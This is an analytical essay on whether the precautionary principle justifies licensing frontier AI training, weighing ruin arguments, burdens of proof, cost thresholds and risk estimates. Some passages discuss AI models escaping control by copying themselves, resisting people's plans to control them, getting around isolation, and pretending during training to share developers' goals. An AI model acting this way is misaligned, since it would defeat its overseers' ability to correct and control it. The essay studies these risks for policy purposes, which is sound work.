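This argument also counts against declining to train a stronger AI model, if that model might prevent some other catastrophe that would end humanity. Both choices then carry a chance of infinite harm, and multiplying infinite harms by their probabilities cannot show which choice is worse. Taleb and colleagues have a partial answer. They would rather remove the cause of a threat than introduce a new intervention against it, because new interventions tend to create threats of their own. On that view, people should not build a stronger model to protect themselves from something else. They similarly compare growing genetically modified (GM) crops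 to prevent famine with playing Russian roulette to escape poverty, but this comparison assumes that the crops are dangerous, which is the point in dispute.

Taleb and colleagues limit their rule to harm that is both systemic and irreversible, so that it does not forbid everyday risks such as crossing the street, where one person's mistake does not endanger everyone else. They exempt vaccination, and they leave small amounts of nuclear power to ordinary risk management because accidents stay local and engineers have studied them extensively. They apply the rule to GM crops because these can spread and crossbreed with wild plants, and almost everyone eats them.

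By this standard, AI fraud and most cyberattacks call for ordinary risk management, while permanent loss of control would be ruin. A model in a sealed facility that its operators can shut down resembles the small nuclear plant, while one that can copy itself across the internet is closer to GM crops. Taleb and colleagues also favour barriers that keep damage from spreading, which is a reason to isolate models during training, with or without a licence. Their treatment of GM crops shows how easily the standard can be stretched to cover harms short of ruin. A crop that everyone eats or an AI model that everyone uses has widespread effects, but those effects need not be irreversible or fatal.

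Taleb and colleagues reply to opponents of regulation, who often treat disagreement among scientists as a reason to wait, that the less people trust their models of a danger, the wider the range of outcomes they should allow for, including the worst ones. Someone who distrusts all forecasts about AI therefore has no grounds for confidence that it is safe.

### Are training runs like spins of a revolver?

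The 63% figure depends on independent exposures with the same chance of ruin each time, and frontier AI training runs differ from this in several ways.

Developers use similar training methods, so their runs may all be safe or all be unsafe for the same reason. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that the current method produces a model nobody can control, and a 99.9% chance that it never does. If the flaw would appear in the first run, the chance of ruin is 0.1% after one run and still 0.1% after 1,000. In that case, a run without disaster is evidence that the next will be safe too, which it would not be if the runs were independent.

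The chance may also change from run to run. If developers learned enough from each model to halve the danger of the next, the chances would be 0.1%, 0.05%, 0.025% and so on, and the total chance of ruin would stay below 0.2% however many runs there were. Ruin becomes practically certain in the long run only if the chances do not shrink fast enough. But each new model is meant to be more capable than the last, so the danger might grow instead. A hundred harmless runs would then be weak evidence that the next one would be safe, because none of them produced a model as capable.

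The risk also depends on the number of training runs. If developers trained 20 models a year that beat the previous best, they would take 50 years to reach 1,000. The chance of ruin in the first ten years would be about 18% if the runs were independent, which is still far more than most people would accept as a risk to humanity's survival. But counting runs may understate the exposure, since a model could also escape control later, while its developer is using it or after its release.

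The calculation shows why a good record so far is weak evidence of safety, and why a risk that looks tolerable once may not be tolerable when taken repeatedly, though it does not give the actual risk from AI. It also shows that the licence could leave a substantial risk in place. If the outside body stopped nine out of ten of the dangerous runs, the risk per run would fall from 0.1% to 0.01%, but 1,000 independent runs would still carry a total risk of nearly 10%. Anyone who fully accepts the argument from ruin should want the outside body to demand near-certainty of safety, and to become stricter as the number of runs grows.

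### The charge of vagueness

Critics, several of whom Ahteensuu discusses, often say that the principle is too vague to guide anyone. The legal scholar Daniel Bodansky objects that it does not specify how much caution to take. Derek Turner and Lauren Hartzell add that the Wingspread statement leaves open who pays for the precautions, what counts as a threat, and what to do when protecting the environment conflicts with protecting human health. Andrew Jordan and Timothy O'Riordan agree that the principle is ill-defined, but they think this is why it stays politically powerful, and that people work out what it means when they meet to decide a particular case.

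Ahteensuu concedes that the principle is vague but argues that this is no reason to drop it. He points out that legislators use the concept of sustainable development even though it also has several definitions. He draws on the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who treats a principle as a reason that officials must consider but that other principles may outweigh. Courts and guidance documents can make the precautionary principle more precise over time. Ahteensuu concludes that the burden of proof lies with those who reject the principle. This is an odd way to defend a rule about burdens of proof, because its critics could as easily place the burden on its supporters.

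The reply works for a general aim in the preamble to a law, which later decisions can fill in. It works less well for an outside body deciding on a licence application, because the developer needs to know in advance what the body will accept. Legislators would have to say how grave a harm the licence is meant to prevent, how much evidence of danger justifies a refusal, and how the developer could respond. That would answer the charge of vagueness, but legislators would be relying on their own judgement rather than on the principle.

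### Whether anyone can prove safety

The nutrition scientist John Hathcock (2000) called the principle an impossible burden of proof for new products. Testers can show that a product is harmful by finding one harm, but they cannot show that it is harmless, because the next test or decade of use may always reveal a harm. If the maker has to prove that there is no risk, a critic can reject any amount of evidence, and no new product can reach the market.

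Hathcock's objection that the burden of proof is impossible to meet is a good one against a demand for proof of zero risk, but regulators can ask for less. If 3,000 people take a drug and none of them suffers a particular side effect, statisticians can be about 95% confident that it affects fewer than one user in 1,000. A regulator can decide that this is good enough, and regulators approve drugs every year on evidence well short of certainty. They can answer Hathcock by setting a standard of proof that a careful developer could meet.

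Safety is harder to demonstrate for permanent loss of control than for drugs. Nobody could run 3,000 trials of a possible catastrophe and count the failures, because even one failure would be unacceptable. Taleb and colleagues also hold that tests cannot reveal every systemic effect of a change to a complex system, so even a long run of successes would not satisfy them. If they are right, no developer can reach near-certainty by testing, and their rule becomes the impossible burden that Hathcock described. They would accept that result for ruinous risks because they see the alternative as gambling with everything.

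Supporters of the licence who want developers to be able to pass can accept a standard below near-certainty and admit that some risk remains. Alternatively, they can rely on something besides trials, such as physical limits on what the model can reach or an understanding of why it behaves as it does. Supporters who do neither are asking for a ban and should argue for one.

### Whether precaution forbids everything

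The best-known objection comes from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that every precaution creates its own risks, so a principle that forbids risky steps must forbid the precaution too. He writes that the principle threatens to paralyse, "forbidding regulation, inaction, and every step in between". Ahteensuu quotes an example from Gary Comstock, who argued that the principle both forbids and requires developing GM crops. In the licence dispute, it would forbid both training a stronger model, which might escape control, and the licence, which might lead to deaths by delaying cures.

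Ahteensuu answers that the definitions are not contradictory, since none of them requires people both to take a precaution and not to take it. He says the problem arises when people apply a definition to the precaution as well as to the original danger. He is right about the cause, but legislators would still not know what to do.

The philosopher Daniel Steel offers a more practical reply in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014). He requires a precaution to be proportionate, which for him has two parts:

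- Consistency: the version of the principle that recommends the precaution must not also recommend against it.
- Efficiency: among the precautions that pass this test, people should prefer those with fewer costs and side effects.

To apply the precautionary principle consistently, people must first set the level of harm and the level of evidence that trigger it, then apply both to every option. A rule to act against any catastrophe for which scientists can describe a credible mechanism may call for a tax on carbon emissions, because climate change meets both conditions. The tax may slow economic growth, but the rule does not forbid it unless scientists can describe a credible mechanism by which it could cause a catastrophe. Sunstein's paralysis, in which the principle forbids every option, arises only when the levels are so low that every option meets them.

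If the rule covers any action that might cause many deaths, it counts against the licence as well as against training, because delayed cures may cause many deaths. The supporter of the licence can avoid this problem by limiting the rule to permanent loss of human control, which a delayed cure would not cause. But the evidence for that harm is the weakest, so the supporter also has to accept a lower standard of evidence. The opponent's scenario of a less careful rival may then qualify too, because it ends in the same loss of control. The licence passes the test of consistency only if it covers the likely rivals, or if the evidence that a rival would lose control is clearly weaker than the evidence that the licensed developers would.

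If strict isolation during training would protect people as well as the licence at less cost, efficiency favours isolation. But an opponent of the licence who argues this has to show that isolation works on models that are good at getting around it.

Sunstein is less hostile to precaution than people who cite him against AI regulation suggest. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) point out in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that he accepts a role for the principle when people face a possible catastrophe to which they cannot assign a probability. He calls this the Anti-Catastrophe Principle, and asks regulators to choose the least costly means of achieving their ends. Permanent loss of control over AI seems to be such a case. His objection that precaution leads to paralysis therefore applies to the Wingspread version and others like it, but does not rule out a licence that covers only catastrophic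 risks.

### Choosing by the worst case

In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner tries to say exactly when extreme caution is reasonable. He starts from maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose that, on some scale of value, the outcome of unchecked training could be anywhere from 0 to 100, and the outcome of training under a licence anywhere from 40 to 80. Someone following maximin would choose the licence, because its worst outcome is 40 rather than 0, and disregard the chance of reaching 100 without it.

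As a rule for everyday life, maximin is hopeless. It would keep people from ever driving to a friend's wedding. Gardiner therefore adopts three conditions from the political philosopher John Rawls and adds one of his own:

- People have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- They care relatively little about what they could gain above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options have outcomes that they cannot accept.
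- The outcomes they are considering are realistic.

Frontier AI meets the condition that probabilities be hard to estimate fairly well, because there is no record of past losses of control to estimate from. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers believed that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The survey shows that the worry is common among people who know the field, but it doesn't measure the risk. The chance that people would die because of a delay is just as hard to estimate.

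Hardly anyone would accept a permanent loss of human control if it led to extinction, so unchecked training has an unacceptable possible outcome. But if a rival outside the licensing scheme could still lose control, licensing has the same worst outcome, and maximin, which ranks options by their worst outcomes, favours neither option. The cautious option has to guarantee an acceptable minimum, and a licence in one country may not be able to do that.

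The realism condition excludes fantasies, such as the idea that scratching one's nose might end the world. Loss of control partly meets it, because tests support some of the steps towards it but not the claim that people could never recover.

The most doubtful of the four conditions is that people care little about the gains they would give up. The promised gains from stronger AI include cures for fatal diseases, and a person with such a disease cares about a cure more than almost anything else. Opponents of regulation put great weight on these gains. Druzin and colleagues quote the legal scholar John McGinnis, who says that AI is certain to bring substantial benefits, while there is no consensus that it threatens human existence. If he is right about the benefits, Gardiner's argument does not apply, and people have to weigh the gains against the danger.

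The supporter can reply that the licence delays the gains rather than abolishing them. If reviews take three months, people lose three months of whatever the new model would have added to today's. That may matter little to a healthy person. The delay could be fatal to someone who is dying, but only if the model would have produced a treatment in time, which is unlikely given how long treatments take to test. If reviews take ten years, or the outside body refuses every application, the loss is much larger and the reply fails.

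The guaranteed minimum, life with today's AI models and medicine, is also comfortable for some people and poor for others, and those who find it comfortable are more likely to write the rules. Gardiner's conditions thus moderately support a licence that covers the main rivals and has prompt reviews, but they give little support to a long halt unless the danger is so great that even the sick would choose to wait.

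### The argument from international law

Druzin and colleagues argue that states already have a legal duty to regulate AI that might cause human extinction. They regard the precautionary principle as a general principle of international law that has spread from the environment to public health and dangerous technologies, and they connect it to states' duty to protect the right to life. They also want developers to bear the burden of proof, and argue that states should not allow AI products onto the market until people fully understand their possible adverse effects, including any threat to human existence.

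Their reason is that developers hold the information, and they draw on a dispute about nuclear weapons to support it. In 1974 the International Court of Justice closed a case that New Zealand had brought against French nuclear tests in the atmosphere, after France undertook to stop them. New Zealand could return to the court if something affected the basis of that judgment. It returned in 1995, when France was about to resume underground testing at two Pacific atolls. The court dismissed the request by 12 votes to 3, because only new tests in the atmosphere would have affected the basis of the 1974 judgment.

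Judge Christopher Weeramantry, one of the three dissenters, pointed out in his opinion (International Court of Justice, 1995) that someone who complains of irreversible damage may be unable to prove it, because the other side has most of the evidence. France had allowed three limited scientific investigations at Mururoa and none at Fangataufa, where the larger explosions had taken place. Its representatives accused New Zealand of imagining "disasters of Hollywoodian proportions" and cited measurements showing less radioactivity at Mururoa than in Paris. Weeramantry asked instead whether the rock would go on holding the waste from more than 100 explosions. He thought it might withstand a thousand more or might be close to its limit, and nobody could tell from the available evidence.

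He saw two ways to handle the burden of proof. The court could require New Zealand to show a *prima facie* case, meaning enough evidence to need an answer, or it could presume the danger until France proved the tests safe. He considered the reversed burden well enough established in international law for the court to use. But he left the burden with New Zealand and found that its evidence of cracks, subsidence and underwater landslides met it. His opinion is therefore weaker support for reversing the burden than it may seem, even apart from being a dissent.

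Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that reversing the burden of proof lacks sufficient international support, and they cite the International Court of Justice's 2010 judgment in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills. The court held that a precautionary approach might help to interpret a treaty but that it did not reverse the burden of proof. The reach of the principle itself is also uncertain. A panel of the World Trade Organization (WTO) observed in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as a principle of general international law. When Druzin and colleagues apply it to AI developers, they are proposing how the law should develop more than describing the law as it stands.

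The argument about information does not depend on the legal claim, but France withheld information about rock that already existed, whereas no test results exist for an untrained model. Besides disclosure, the argument may support a duty to commission an independent assessment before training, but it hardly supports a duty to prove that the model can be controlled.

New Zealand would have settled for a declaration that France could not lawfully test before completing an environmental impact assessment. Weeramantry noted that if the tests were as safe as France maintained, the assessment would have defeated New Zealand's claim. He accepted that the fears might prove groundless, but thought this could be known only after the assessment.

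Druzin and colleagues would also apply the burden later than the licence does. They would apply it when a product reaches the market, although they agree that developers can deal with the risks effectively only at the design stage.

The supporter may find a weaker reading of international law more useful, under which the principle helps a state defend its actions but does not oblige it to act. Druzin and colleagues cite a WTO ruling on asbestos that allows a government setting health policy to rely in good faith on a qualified and respected minority of scientists. A government that refused to admit foreign AI models made by unlicensed developers could use the same defence if the developers' home country complained.

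### The proactionary principle

In 2004, the philosopher Max More proposed an opposite rule, the proactionary principle. It starts from the value of people's freedom to innovate and places the burden of proof on those who want to restrict a technology. They should judge risks by the available science, not by popular fears. They must also count the losses a restriction would cause, including the benefits it would keep people from developing. If a restriction is still justified, it should be proportionate to the size and probability of the harm it is meant to prevent.

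Much of More's proposal agrees with the European Commission, which also asks for proportionality, scientific evaluation and an account of what is lost by acting. But while a risk remains unclear, the Commission would let officials restrict a product, whereas More would let people go on developing it. In the licence dispute, More's rule would require the supporter to show that training a stronger model is dangerous enough to justify the restriction. The supporter would probably fail for lack of evidence, as the developer would under the Wingspread rule.

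More's rule corrects a real bias. Officials hear more about the harm they allow than about the benefits they prevent, because patients harmed by a new drug can complain, while those who die for lack of a drug that nobody developed usually do not know what they missed. Innovation has also gone well in most fields because people tried things, made mistakes and corrected them. Even Taleb and colleagues praise this kind of progress, provided the mistakes stay small enough for others to learn from.

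That proviso causes trouble for the proactionary principle when it is applied to frontier AI. If a new model writes faulty software or gives bad medical advice, its developer can withdraw and improve it, so there is a good case for letting people try. But nobody could correct a permanent loss of control. A supporter of the licence can accept More's rule for nearly all software and ask for an exception where a mistake would be irreversible. By More's standard, the supporter would then need some evidence that a particular kind of training could lead to such a mistake, and the fact that nobody has ruled it out would not be enough.

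## Unequal costs of error

The precautionary and proactionary principles differ over which mistake people should risk when the facts are uncertain. A false alarm is acting against a harm that would not have come, and a missed danger is failing to act against one that does. Requiring a licence to train stronger AI models would be a false alarm if the models would have stayed under control without it. Allowing unchecked training would be a missed danger if one of those models permanently escaped control.

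Better evidence can make both mistakes rarer. But with the evidence they already have, people can usually avoid more of one only by making more of the other, so they have to decide which is worse.

### The emergency room and the criminal court

Huw Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, borrows a comparison from fellow philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency doctors try hard not to send home anyone who is having a heart attack, and accept that many of the patients they keep in will turn out to be healthy. Criminal courts try hard not to convict the innocent, and accept that some guilty people will go free. Even if errors are equally likely in both places, the worse error is a missed danger in the hospital and a false alarm in court.

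The two standards can be far apart. Suppose that missing a heart attack is 99 times as bad as keeping a healthy patient in for tests. Doctors then do less harm on average by keeping in anyone whose chance of a heart attack is above 1%, since the expected harms are equal at 1% (1% × 99 = 99% × 1). If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a court should convict only when the chance of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%.

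Douglas thinks that scientists should consider the consequences of their errors. She rejects exempting them because everyone else has to consider such consequences, which is why there are charges such as reckless driving. Her view does not require anyone to exaggerate a risk. Doctors can keep a patient in hospital because of a 2% chance of a heart attack without believing that the patient is having one.

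### Big bang, low bar

Price thinks that public debate about AI neglects this point, and offers "big bang, low bar" as a slogan for it. His argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The more disastrous a possible failure, the more improbable it must be before people can safely ignore it.
2. If AI destroyed humanity, that would be about as disastrous as a failure can be.
3. Some of the leading scientists in the field warn that it might.
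4. The people who dismiss the warning have not shown that it is improbable enough to ignore.
5. Conclusion: people should take the warning seriously.

Price was answering a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that called warnings about future AI risks fearmongering and urged people to discuss AI's present risks instead. He says the editors lacked the expertise to be as sure as they needed to be, though he does not say they were wrong about AI. He also says people can attend to present and future risks together.

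The first two premises are hard to reject. The fourth is more open to dispute because, as Price acknowledges, major scientists also doubt the danger. He replies that the doubters need a much stronger case, since they would do far more harm if they were wrong.

His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber-like O-ring seals in the booster rockets had failed after a freezing night. Six months earlier, Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that supplied the rockets, had warned his managers of a catastrophe. On the eve of the launch, he and his colleagues argued for hours that it was too cold to fly. Their managers at first recommended a delay, but gave way after one NASA official said he was appalled and another asked whether they wanted him to wait until April.

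The engineers in this case had designed the system that failed and knew how it was likely to fail. Price concedes that scientists who warn about AI are less closely connected to the danger, because nobody has built the system they fear. NASA could also have removed much of the danger by waiting for a warmer day, but developers who wait before training a stronger model need to know what they are waiting for. Under the licence, they would wait for an accepted case for control, but nobody knows how long that would take.

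Price also suggests commercial aviation's accident rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could destroy humanity. With about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, that rate is roughly one accident per 10 million flights. NASA's managers said that they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophic failure, while engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman consulted put the chance at about 1 in 100. Price considers neither figure good enough for AI.

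The limit is less precise than it looks, because Price does not say what corresponds to a flight, which could be a training run, a year of use or the whole future of AI. No developer could prove that an untrained model met the limit, so it would not work as a condition for a licence. It is much more reasonable as a level below which people could safely ignore the danger, which is mostly how Price uses it.

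### When a measure is worth its cost

Price says little about the harm a false alarm would do, which depends on how people respond to the warning. Paying researchers to investigate costs little even if the danger turns out to be imaginary. A ban on stronger models could result in a great many deaths if those models would have been safe and found cures. One can therefore accept weak evidence as grounds for research while requiring strong evidence for a ban.

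A simple rule shows how high each bar should be. Let *p* be the chance of a loss of size *L*, and suppose that a measure costing *C* lowers this chance by *d*. Without the measure, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. With it, people expect to lose (*p* − *d*) × *L* and also pay *C*. The measure is worth taking if the second total is smaller, which is the case when:

*d* × *L* > *C*, or equivalently *d* > *C* / *L*

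If *C* is 1 and *L* is 10,000, *d* must exceed 0.01%, so the measure must prevent the loss in more than one case in 10,000. The table applies the rule to four responses. The costs are illustrative and include harms such as delayed cures as well as money.

| Response | Example | Cost *C* | Smallest worthwhile reduction if *L* = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Fund research on whether models would try to escape | 0.1 | 0.001% |
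| Monitor | Test every new model and report incidents | 1 | 0.01% |
| Restrict | Adopt the licence | 10 | 0.1% |
| Prohibit | Ban stronger models permanently | 500 | 5% |

Investigating a possible risk is worthwhile because it helps people choose better measures later and may show them that a restriction is unnecessary, although it does not make a model safer by itself.

The rule counts only how much a measure reduces the danger. A 10% danger does not justify a measure that would leave it at 10%. But halving a 0.05% chance of losing 10,000 prevents an expected loss of 2.5, so a measure that does this at a cost of 1 is worth taking. No measure can remove more danger than there is, so a measure cannot be worth its cost *C* if the probability *p* of the loss *L* is below *C* / *L*. People can therefore safely ignore a danger only when it is too small to justify even the least costly useful response.

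Campaigners often argue from the size of the danger alone, saying for example that nobody would board a plane with a 5% chance of crashing. To justify requiring a licence, they also have to say how much it would reduce the risk.

A model by the economist Li Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, shows why people who disagree about the danger of AI may still agree on a safety measure. In Gan's scenario, a developer takes 18 months to get from AI that can automate coding to AI that outperforms the top human experts, and divides its computing power between making models more capable, making them safer and serving customers. Moving some of the customers' share to safety research, mostly early on, would cut the chance of a catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% in a version with a lower initial risk. Customers would lose up to 11.5% of the services they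 would otherwise receive in those 18 months.

By the threshold rule, the measure is worth taking in the first version if a catastrophe would be worse than losing 48% of those services (11.5 / 0.24). In the second, the catastrophe would have to be worse than losing about 105% of them (11.5 / 0.11), slightly more than the whole 18 months' worth. A permanent loss of human control would be far worse than either loss. Gan warns that the figures come from a scenario built on judgements about risk, not from estimates, and the conclusion depends on safety research working about as well as the model assumes.

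In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh raises the difficulty of whether to assess AI models one at a time or as a series. One slightly stronger model adds very little danger, but a long series of them may add a lot. A precautionary principle that applies only above a certain level of danger could therefore permit every model in a series that it would forbid as a whole. She compares some AI risks to a financial crisis, in which banks gradually become more fragile without anyone noticing until a shock brings them down. She doubts that politicians, who tend to think in the short term, would choose to assess the whole series.

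The threshold rule largely avoids this problem because it has no fixed level of danger. Suppose refusing one model costs 1 and lowers the danger by 0.005%, which prevents an expected loss of 0.5. Refusing it is not worthwhile, and neither is refusing 100 such models, which costs 100 and prevents an expected loss of about 50. The verdict can change if some costs are shared, for example because legislators set up the outside body once for all models. People go wrong when they compare the cost of delaying one model with the danger from all of them, or the cost of delaying all of them with the danger from one.

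### When a measure moves the danger elsewhere

The reduction *d* has to include what a measure does to everyone, including people outside its reach. Suppose that the licence makes the developers it covers safer, but their rivals abroad gain ground and take more risks. These figures are again illustrative:

| Chance of permanent loss of control | Without the licence | With the licence |
|---|---|---|
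| From licensed developers | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| From their rivals | 0.5% | 1.2% |
| Total | 2.5% | 2.7% |

Because both disasters could happen, adding the two chances overstates the total, but here by less than 0.03 percentage points. The licence cuts the chance of disaster from the developers it covers by a quarter, but the total chance rises by 0.2 percentage points. With *L* at 10,000, the expected loss rises by 20, so the licence would be a mistake even if it cost nothing.

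The result depends on how much the rivals' risk rises. If it rose only to 0.8%, the total would fall to 2.3%, and the licence would prevent an expected loss of 20 at a cost of 10. The licence is worthwhile as long as the rivals' risk stays below 0.9%. An opponent who mentions rivals therefore has to say how much more dangerous the licence would make them, and a supporter cannot only show that licensed developers would become safer.

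Delay can also raise the danger from a developer that obeys the rules. Gan distinguishes the danger of using a model, which grows with each month of use, from the danger of training a stronger one, which is the same at any speed. Slower progress keeps each model in use for longer, which increases the first danger. In Gan's scenario, slowing down can still be worthwhile because it gives researchers more time to make the next model safe. A licence that delayed training while nobody worked on safety would not provide that benefit.

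### Survival stories

People who warn of an AI catastrophe usually have to describe how it would happen, and critics then dismiss the description as speculative. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen and colleagues reverse the task and ask optimists to explain how humanity would survive. They start from an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and extremely powerful AI systems will destroy humanity. If humanity survives, at least one premise must be false. Cappelen and colleagues describe four ways this could happen, and a challenge to each:

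- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful. But AI has been improving quickly, and a great deal of talent and money is going into improving it further.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research. But the whole world would have to agree, although everyone wants the benefits of advanced AI.
- Alignment: powerful AI systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity. But they may compete with people for resources and resist people's plans to control them.
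- Oversight: people reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. But ever more powerful AI requires ever more reliable safeguards, and there are limits to how reliable people can make them.

Cappelen and colleagues say that this puts the burden of proof on sceptics of the danger. It does so for sceptics who are confident that humanity will survive, since they should be able to say why. Sceptics who merely think that nobody has made a good case for the second premise have not predicted anything, so they do not owe anyone a survival story. In Cappelen and colleagues' sense, humanity also survives if AI systems take political control but leave people free in their personal lives. A supporter of the licence would count that as a disaster, so the chance of permanent loss of control may be higher than the chance of destruction.

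The survival stories also allow an estimate of the danger, because humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. If each has a 50% chance of failing and they are independent, the chance that all four fail is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. The result is very sensitive to the inputs. It rises to about 66% if each has a 90% chance of failing, and falls to 0.01% if each has a 10% chance.

### Whether safeguards fail together

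Multiplying the chances is correct if the safeguards are independent. It is also correct if the chance given for each one already assumes that the earlier ones have failed, which is how Cappelen and colleagues do it. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, accepts their formula but argues that 50% is too optimistic for oversight once alignment has failed. People would probably use AI to oversee powerful AI, and that works only if the overseeing AI is aligned. If half of oversight's chance of success depends on aligned AI, only 25% is left when alignment fails. Oversight then fails 75% of the time, and the total becomes 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75, or about 9.4%. (Grossi calls this an increase of roughly 33%, but it is 50%.)

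Oversight may also depend on a ban, because banning powerful AI is a crude way to keep it from doing harm. If a third of oversight's chance of success depends on alignment, a third on a ban and a third on neither, oversight has only about a 17% chance of success once alignment and a ban have failed. The chance that all four safeguards fail is then about 10.4%. It would be 50% if they always failed together.

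The same problem affects the layers of protection that developers build. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* gives the example of ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten safeguards fail together once in 10 billion cases, but if they always fail together, having ten is no better than having one.

The paper checks seven real methods of making AI safe against seven conditions in which they might fail, to see how much their weaknesses overlap. Training on human ratings, training on ratings from another AI, and using a weaker AI to supervise a stronger one are all easy to apply to today's models, but they share almost all their weaknesses. For example, each might fail if a model learned early in training to pretend that it shared its developers' goals. Two other methods complement each other much better: having AI systems debate in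 front of a human judge, and adjusting a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. This analysis is theoretical and tentative, but it gives the outside body a reason to ask any developer that lists many safeguards what would make several of them fail at once.

Other considerations lower the estimate. Dung objects in *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe* that the four stories may not cover every way to survive, so the method may overestimate the danger. For example, some futures with many superhuman AI systems fit none of the four stories well. Grossi calculates the effect of adding a fifth story for ways to survive that nobody has thought of. If that story has a 50% chance of failing, the original figure halves to about 3.1%. If it contained four separate stories, each with a 50% chance of failing, the figure would be about 0.4%.

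These estimates range from 0.4% to 10.4% only because people divide up the possibilities differently before giving each an even chance, not because anyone has learned anything new about AI. Grossi concludes that there is no sensible basis for assigning a probability, or even a range, to the stories nobody has thought of. The 6.25% is therefore best treated as an illustration. The method is more useful for testing extreme optimism. For the chance of destruction to be as low as 1 in 10 million, each of four equally reliable, independent safeguards would have to fail less than 1.8% of the time, and few people could defend that much confidence in all four.

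### Whether the probabilities are good enough to use

In 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued on their site, AI Snake Oil, that estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe are too unreliable to guide policy, because there is no good set of similar past events to base them on. They recommended policies that make sense across a range of estimates and would help even if the danger were negligible. They also thought that restricting AI was likely to increase the danger. A reader replied that if nobody can forecast the danger, nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase it.

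The reader is right about that, but it is still worth looking for policies that work across a range of estimates, and the threshold rule can help to find them. Suppose that estimates of the danger run from 0.1% to 10%, and that monitoring would remove at least a fifth of it, whatever its size. Monitoring would then lower the chance of disaster by at least 0.02 percentage points. The table shows that a reduction of 0.01 points is enough to justify monitoring, so it is worthwhile across the whole range. A ban requires a reduction of 5 points, so even a perfect ban would be worthwhile only if the danger were above 5%. People who disagree about the danger can therefore agree on monitoring but will probably disagree about a ban, which makes unreliable estimates a much stronger objection to costly measures than to inexpensive ones.

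Better estimates may also be possible. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) notes that analyses of AI catastrophes usually convey uncertainty through several stories and seldom through explicit probabilities, which makes them hard to use for setting thresholds or comparing policies. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) argues that analysts can reduce the uncertainty by tracing how each hazard could lead to harm and estimating how likely that is. According to the paper, some uncertainty would remain, partly because a model's behaviour in a laboratory does not show for certain how it will behave elsewhere.

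### Tiny chances of vast harm

Another objection is that the threshold rule would let tiny chances of vast harm dominate every decision. Blaise Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that people should live as believers because even a small chance of infinite happiness outweighs any earthly loss. The rule seems to allow the same kind of reasoning. With *L* at a trillion and *C* at 1, a measure is worth taking if it lowers the chance of disaster by more than one in a trillion. Nobody could detect so small a change, so anyone could justify almost any measure by imagining a large enough disaster.

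Supporters of the licence can reply that the chance they have in mind is greater than one in a trillion. Many experts also take the danger seriously, and tests support some of the steps that would lead to it. These points answer the charge that concern about AI merely repeats Pascal's argument, but the objection still applies to anyone who says that the smallest conceivable chance of extinction justifies a ban.

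Hansson's test of opposite effects is a further defence, because an imaginary disaster that a measure might cause can cancel out one it might prevent. Anyone proposing the measure therefore has to give evidence that it would reduce the overall danger.

A very large *L* also helps the supporter of the licence less than it seems to. In the example with rivals, the licence raised the total danger by 0.2 percentage points, so if *L* were a million instead of 10,000, the expected loss from adopting it would rise from 20 to 2,000. A greater possible disaster makes it more important to know whether the licence raises or lowers the danger, but describing the disaster in more frightening terms does not help to establish which it does.

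### Uncertainty is not safety

The economist Tyler Cowen argued in 2023 that nobody can foresee where AI will lead, just as nobody foresaw the effects of the printing press, so people should go ahead with it. The writer Scott Alexander replied that this was a "safe uncertainty fallacy", the mistake of reasoning that because nobody can predict what will happen, everything will be fine. If astronomers saw an alien starship approaching Earth, nobody could predict what the aliens would do, but that would be no reason to relax.

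Alexander also argued that someone with no information about a claim should give it a 50% chance, and that anyone who prefers another figure needs a specific argument for it. This is less convincing for AI, because Grossi's calculations show that giving every possibility an equal chance leads to very different answers depending on how people list the possibilities. Ignorance about AI does not show that it is safe or that the risk is 50%.

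Alexander is right about the fallacy, and supporters of a halt can commit it too. Nobody has much experience of halting a technology that several countries want, so nobody can predict the effects of a halt. It would be a mistake to infer from this that a halt would be safe.

### Learning before use and learning from use

If people expect to know more about a risk later, they may do better to wait. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman studied this in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). In their model, a new technology makes many industries more productive but may also cause a disaster, and society gradually learns how likely that is. The best policy is to adopt the technology slowly at first, and usually to speed up as disaster comes to seem less likely. If the possible damage grows with the technology's power, faster technical progress can be a reason for slower adoption.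 Without regulation, companies adopt the technology too quickly because other people bear part of the damage.

Waiting can be better than going ahead with a technology that might be dangerous. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a technology is dangerous, and that using it everywhere would then cause a loss of 100. Going ahead now carries an expected loss of 10. If waiting a year means losing benefits worth 5, and researchers will know by then whether the technology is dangerous, it is better to wait.

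The calculation depends on researchers learning something during the year. Some problems appear only when people use a technology, and in those cases waiting costs 5 and teaches researchers nothing. Gan reports that in a 2025 model by Joshua Gans, another economist, learning from use generally favours faster adoption.

When people can learn about a technology only by using it, a limited trial may be the best choice. If they use it in 5% of cases for a year, they lose 4.75 in benefits and face an expected harm of 0.5. The total of 5.25 is well below the 10 for using it everywhere, and they learn from the trial. This works where fewer uses mean less harm, but not for permanent loss of control, because a single use might cause the whole loss.

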